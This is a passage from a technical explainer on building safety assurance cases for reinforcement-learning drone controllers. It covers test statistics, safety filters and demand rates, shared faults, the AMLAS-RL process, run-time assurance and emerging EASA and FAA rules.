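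Flight tests alone are too few to establish a very low failure rate. After 60 flights without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%. Measurements are more informative than pass or fail results. Suppose the model predicts a stopping distance of 22.5 metres, and 20 test flights give an average of 24.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. No flight crossed the fence, but the model clearly underestimates the stopping distance by about 7%, and the developer should correct it before trusting the simulated failure rate.

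*MAVEN* (2026) compares simulation and flight as a quadrotor's weight changes. Magnets attached while it hovered raised its mass from 330 grams to 440 and then 550. The same policy flew the course three times without landing, and its paths remained very similar. This is good evidence that the policy adapts to a heavier load, but three flights provide almost no information about rare failures.

Flight logs can also show which requirement failed and by how much. In a thesis written at the German Aerospace Center, Schirmer divides a recorded flight into segments and matches each with the relevant part of the specification. A second method in the thesis finds the smallest change to the recording that would have met the specification. If the inspection drone dropped below its minimum altitude for half a second during landing, the developer could then examine the final descent instead of the whole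 flight. Schirmer applied these methods to cases including an autonomous landing on a ship, and separately tested run-time monitors in flight.

### After retraining

Retraining invalidates both the old test results and any closed-loop proofs. The developer can keep the test scenarios, the measurements of the aircraft and any safety-filter proof that holds for every policy. Timing results remain useful if the network's structure and the flight computer haven't changed, although a short repeat test is wise.

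Old failures make good regression tests, but a retrained controller can pass them and still perform worse in other conditions. After Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training, their drone's success rate in strong wind rose from 55% to 95%. Their slides give no new figures for still air or for the cluster of trees, so it's unclear whether the policy got worse there. Developers therefore need to repeat the whole set of tests, with new random conditions not used in training.

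Repeated attempts to pass a test also weaken the statistical evidence from a pass. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that all fail on 3% of flights, and tests each on 100 episodes. The chance that a given version passes all 100 is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 62%. The developer could pick that version and report a clean test, even though it is no safer than the others. To get a valid bound, the developer should choose the version first and then test it on a new set of episodes. If it fails and the developer retrains it, the next version needs another new set.

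## What each kind of evidence adds to the assurance case

Suppose the inspection drone's developer has a filter with a proof, a policy trained with penalties and varied wind, and a set of test results. To turn these into an assurance case, the developer first chooses a claim that evidence can support, which needs a rate and some conditions. One such claim is that on inspection flights at this site, at up to 15 metres per second and in wind below a stated limit, the drone crosses its fence on at most 1 flight in 100,000. "The drone is safe" is too vague, and nobody can show that the drone will never cross its fence, because motors and receivers sometimes fail.

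### Six smaller claims

The argument for this claim depends on six smaller ones:

- The software has the right fence, and the operator keeps to the stated conditions.
- The real drone can stop before the fence from every state in the admissible set.
- While the filter works, no command from the policy takes the drone out of that set.
- The policy rarely needs the filter.
- The filter works almost every time the policy needs it.
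- Faults that defeat the policy and the filter together are very rare.

The table shows what each method can contribute. For a built-in limit, "the filter" means the layer or list that enforces the limit.

| Sub-claim | Filter | Built-in limit | Penalty | Changed environment | Test campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right fence and conditions | No | No | No | No | Partly, if a flight exposes a misplaced fence |
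| Real drone can stop in time | No, assumes it | No, assumes it | No | No | Yes, within the conditions measured |
| No command leaves the set | Yes, by proof | Yes, by proof | No | No | Can find coding errors |
| Policy rarely needs the filter | No | No | Can make it true | Can make it true | Yes, by counting |
| Filter works when needed | Proof covers the method, not the hardware | Proof covers the method, not the hardware | No | No | Yes, by forcing the filter to act |
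| Shared faults are very rare | Only if it has separate sensors and hardware | Only if it has separate sensors and hardware | No | Can make the policy cope with some of them | Partly, by injecting known faults |

Training can make a sub-claim true without being evidence for it. For example, a penalty may be the reason the policy seldom heads for the geofence, but an assurer still has to count how often it does.

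The filter's proof is the most durable evidence because it still holds after the controller is retrained, but only measurements can show that the real drone brakes as well as the proof assumes. None of the five methods gives much support to the first sub-claim. If someone enters a fence 10 metres too far out, even a perfect filter will enforce the wrong fence. Surveying the site and having a second person check the coordinates would help more than running many more simulated flights.

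A built-in limit has much the same strengths as a filter, but the policy may rely on it constantly, as the policy on Yun and colleagues' quadrotor did. If a limit relied on in this way failed on 1 flight in 10,000, the drone would exceed it about that often, because the policy would add no protection of its own.

### What a penalty is worth

Call a flight a demand if the drone would cross the fence without the filter. The crossing rate is then roughly

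crossing rate = df + c

where d is the share of flights with a demand, f is the chance that the filter fails on a demand, and c is the chance per flight of a fault that defeats both the policy and the filter.

Suppose the policy needs the filter once in 10 flights and the filter fails once in 10,000 demands. If the policy and filter share no faults, the drone crosses the fence on 1 flight in 100,000. If a penalty in training cuts demands to 1 in 1,000 flights, the crossing rate falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million.

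But the policy and the filter may use the same satellite receiver. If the receiver reports a badly wrong position on 1 flight in a million, then on that flight the policy flies the aircraft toward the fence and the filter does not stop it. The table includes this fault and shows fence crossings per million flights.

| Design | From filter failures | From shared faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand on 1 flight in 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
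| Demand on 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Demand on 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |
| Demand on 1 in 1,000, shared fault on 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The original policy narrowly misses the target of 10 crossings per million flights. With the penalty, the drone is ten times safer overall and easily meets the target. Reducing demands by another factor of a hundred would make it hardly any safer, and the developer would do better to add a second position sensor of a different kind.

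The penalty strengthens the assurance case only through the measured demand rate, which is how often the policy needs the filter. The size of the penalty is irrelevant. If the developer multiplies it by ten and the policy still needs the filter on 1 flight in 10, the assurance case is no stronger. The developer also cannot assume that a training recipe will work as well next time, because results can vary widely with the random seed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to assume that they can learn little more from the reward than whether training is succeeding and has converged.

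### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying d by f is valid only if f is the failure rate for the demands that this particular policy produces. Suppose 99 out of 100 demands come from careless turns towards the fence, which the filter always corrects. The other comes from a gust beyond the filter's margin, and the filter fails in 1 out of 100 such gusts. Its average failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 demands, as before.

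Now training with a penalty stops the policy from making careless turns. Demands on the filter drop from 1 in 10 flights to 1 in 1,000, but gusts cause all the remaining ones, and the filter fails on 1 in 100 of those. The drone therefore still crosses the fence on 1 flight in 100,000, the same rate as before. A developer who kept using the filter's old failure rate would claim 1 in 10 million. The filter therefore needs testing against the demands that remain after training.

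A shared model can be as harmful as a shared sensor. If the simulator and the filter both model the brakes at full strength, the policy and a filter with no margin both start braking 22.5 metres from the fence. With a weak battery the drone needs 25 metres, so both brake too late. If this happens on 1 flight in 10,000, it causes 100 crossings per million flights, far more than everything else in the table.

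Varying the simulated drone's properties can prevent this, because a policy trained with weak brakes may stop the drone in time even when the filter's model is wrong. For an assurer, this is probably the best reason to train the policy on a wider range of aircraft than the filter assumes.

### Counting demands

Counting the filter's corrections overcounts demands, because a barrier filter brakes early and the policy might have braked in time by itself. A simulator can test this by copying the flight at the first correction and continuing the copy without the filter. If the copy crosses the fence, the flight counts as a demand.

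This method suits a filter that fails just when it is needed. If the filter is more likely to crash and stay off for the whole flight, the developer should also simulate flights with it off from take-off, because a policy trained with a filter may fly badly without it.

Splitting the crossing rate into parts makes testing much easier. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 flights without a demand support a demand rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 demands without a filter failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Their product, 1 in 10 million, is the figure for crossings without shared faults. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so confidence in the product is at least 90%. Testing the same rate directly would take about 30 million flights without a crossing.

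At 20 flights a day, 3,000 real flights take 150 days, which is slow but feasible. If the filter never intervenes during those flights, they provide no demands to count. Normal operation can't supply the 30,000 demands, because a policy that needs the filter on 1 flight in 1,000 would take 30 million flights to produce them. The developer has to force them, for instance with a test controller that keeps steering at the fence, as the pilot of the X-62A did. At ten seconds each, they would take about 83 hours on the real flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft. The test also has to include gusts and weak brakes, because otherwise it would cover only the easy demands.

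The shared fault rate is harder to support. A simulator contains only a model of the receiver, and most operators cannot make 3 million real flights. The evidence has to come from failure records for the parts and from a design in which the policy and the filter share as little as possible.

In conventional aviation practice, engineers assign probabilities to hardware failures but address programming errors through a rigorous development process. A certifier may therefore accept a failure rate for the filter's processor but reject one for errors in its code. Calculating failure probabilities helps engineers decide where to focus their effort, but it doesn't replace careful development of the filter.

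### Bragg and Habli's argument

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) proposes a more general safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language in which boxes contain claims and lines connect each claim to the ones that support it. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, makes sense only once someone has defined the system and its environment and determined what the people affected would accept.

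Four claims support it:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When it changes its behaviour in response to rewards or costs, it does so without introducing a new hazard.
- If it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- It is safe in that state.

This structure is appealing because it covers the whole operation, including transitions between conditions. For the inspection drone, the safe configuration is the tested policy flying inside the admissible set, the move to safety is braking, and the fail-safe state is a hover. The fence case is incomplete on the last point, because the drone can hover only until its battery runs low. The developer also has to show that it can land somewhere acceptable.

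The claim about changing behaviour fits the drone less well, because Bragg and Habli had in mind systems that keep learning in service. The drone's policy changes only when the developer retrains it on the ground. The claim then becomes that the new version is no more hazardous than the old one, and new tests have to support it.

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for all four claims to later work, but they say the choice of reward and cost is relevant to the first two. They warn that an overprotective choice could remove the benefit of learning and an overly permissive one could increase the risk. The hovering policy described earlier is an example of the first problem, and the policy that takes the shortcut is an example of the second.

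Their more useful suggestion is to track leading indicators, measurements that give warning before an accident. The filter's demand rate is a good indicator. If the assumed rate in the assurance case is 1 demand in 1,000 flights, the operator should expect about one demand in every two batches of 500 flights. If a single batch contains five demands, the chance of seeing that many or more at the assumed rate is less than 1 in 5,000. Something has probably changed, such as the brakes, the wind at the site or the policy's sensors. The filter will most likely have handled all five demands, so the operator learns of the change without a crossing.

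Bragg and Habli also worry that restricting what a system may do during learning could stop it from finding out what is safest. The policies that came to depend on their filters lend this some support. A policy can make mistakes harmlessly in a simulator, but as they point out, the simulator differs from the real environment. They also suggest that a learning system might write its own safety case, an idea they call "highly contentious". Such a case would at least need an independent check, since its purpose is to convince someone other than the developer.

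### A process for collecting the evidence

Later work at the University of York, where Habli is based, gives developers more guidance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument. Because the method was designed for a fixed set of training data, it didn't suit reinforcement learning well, so Imrie and colleagues adapted it.

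In AMLAS-RL, developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't see while they are building the policy. This guards against developers training version after version until one happens to pass the test.

Imrie and colleagues also require a simulator to have the four properties that AMLAS requires of data. For the fence, accuracy means that the simulated drone brakes like the real one, and completeness means that the simulator includes the weak batteries and gusts the drone will meet. Relevance means that the simulated sensor readings resemble those the policy will receive in flight, and balance means that training visits states near the fence often enough.

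The example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that must deliver goods without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The stated limit on the probability of a collision is 0.1, which about 30 missions without a collision would support. The fence claim is 10,000 times stricter. The vehicle must also spend no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, but this requirement has no stated probability. Testing can reveal a violation but can't prove that none will ever occur, so a developer should either state an acceptable violation rate or plan to prove that the requirement always holds.

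The process is sensible, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* doesn't yet show that it works on a real machine. A demonstration with a physical robot is planned. The process also sets the data requirements before the reward function, even though the reward influences which states the policy explores and so which data it learns from. If a developer adds a fence penalty, the policy may avoid the fence so thoroughly that it gets little practice at braking there. Changing the penalty therefore means checking the balance of the training again.

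### Trusting the filter instead of the policy

Because assuring a learned policy is so difficult, a developer might rely entirely on the filter. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) jointly funded a study of this idea. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applied it on paper to an electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, based on a reference design from Uber's air-taxi project.

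Aviation engineers use development assurance levels to match the rigour of development to the harm a failure could cause. Conventionally, every part of a highly automated landing function would need a high level. Peterson and colleagues instead gave the complicated landing software a low level and assigned high levels to a simpler control mode, a monitor and a switch. The monitor and switch would change to the simpler mode before the aircraft broke a safety requirement. One of the boundaries they worked out was for vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift.

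The case for run-time assurance is strongest when the advanced software is too complicated to analyse. Peterson and colleagues argue that nobody can study every state an adaptive controller might reach, but engineers already know how to develop a simple monitor. They conclude that run-time assurance offers advantages in certifying complex systems while providing equivalent safety.

That equivalence is a matter of judgement. Peterson and colleagues found that what the industry calls assurance objectives are lists of activities with no defined result to compare against, so they derived qualitative levels of confidence and compared the activities needed to reach them. This is a reasonable way to compare two development processes, but it can't show that the two aircraft would crash equally often.

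The study's fallback also depended on a person. Highly trained pilots would fly the aircraft at first, and would do more of the flying when the monitor switched to the simpler mode. Minimally trained pilots would fly it only after the advanced software had matured. An unmanned aircraft has no such first phase, so its fallback must be able to end the flight safely on its own from the start.

A developer who relies only on the filter also loses the benefit of a good policy, because without evidence about the demand rate, the assurer has to assume a demand on every flight. A filter that fails once in 10,000 demands would then allow up to 100 crossings per million flights, ten times the target. To meet the target with no allowance for shared faults, the filter could fail at most once in 100,000 demands, and showing that by testing would take 300,000 forced demands instead of 30,000.

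The filter protects only against the hazards it checks for. A policy that constantly sends rapid, useless motor commands could overheat the motors far from any fence, and the filter would detect no problem until the drone began to fall.

For the inspection drone, it is probably best to develop the filter to the highest standard the project can afford and also count the demands on it. The policy then needs only modest evidence. 300 flights without a demand support a demand rate of at most 1 in 100 flights, which, with the same filter, reduces crossings from filter failures to 1 per million flights. Going much further isn't worthwhile until the developer has dealt with the shared receiver.

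### Where regulators stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI, and its first formal proposal does not cover a policy like the drone's. EASA published that proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a collection of data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

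The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under their oversight (Level 2). It would not cover a drone that inspects a mast with little or no human intervention, which would be at Level 3 (advanced automation). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it is initially limiting how critical an AI system may be and isn't letting systems keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. The fence case already works this way, because a policy that changed in flight would make the demand count out of date.

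Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

Reinforcement learning and Level 3 appear in a separate concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and still listed the paper as a proposed issue in early December. The paper is not binding, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to its opening chapters.

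Several ideas in that guide match parts of the fence case. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and asks developers to define the conditions in which it will operate. At Level 3, a person may step in only when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" may replace the human watching the system. A fence monitor could presumably be part of such an oversight system, although it would cover only one hazard. EASA would also let systems gather experience in "shadow operations", which would be a good time to count demands before anyone relies on the policy.

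A more contentious idea would let a developer lower the assurance level by one step for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures. Saving people from climbing the mast seems a weak reason to develop the drone's filter less rigorously, because the climbers get the benefit while people outside the fence bear the added risk.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 at Level 2 or Level 3A, where a person can still override the system. For Level 3B, where nobody can override it, Mitchell gave 2050. These dates are second-hand and may apply more to airliners than to small drones, but they suggest that developers shouldn't wait for finished rules.

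Industry standards leave a similar gap. ASTM's practice for run-time assurance, F3269-21, helps with the filter and the fallback but does not help show how often the policy needs them. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE planned to limit the first issue of their joint machine-learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to supervised learning completed before the system enters service. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with those that have finished. The drone's frozen policy is in this easier group, but the roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set requirements that an applicant can meet.

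For now, a developer has to work out much of the argument with the authority. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions and suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also proposes a rule for AI-based tools that would make sense for simulators. Under this rule, a tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked. By that reasoning, a simulator used only for training needs less scrutiny, because later tests check the policy it produces. If the developer also uses the simulator to count demands, its errors directly affect the claimed crossing rate, so the authority should ask how well it matches the real drone.
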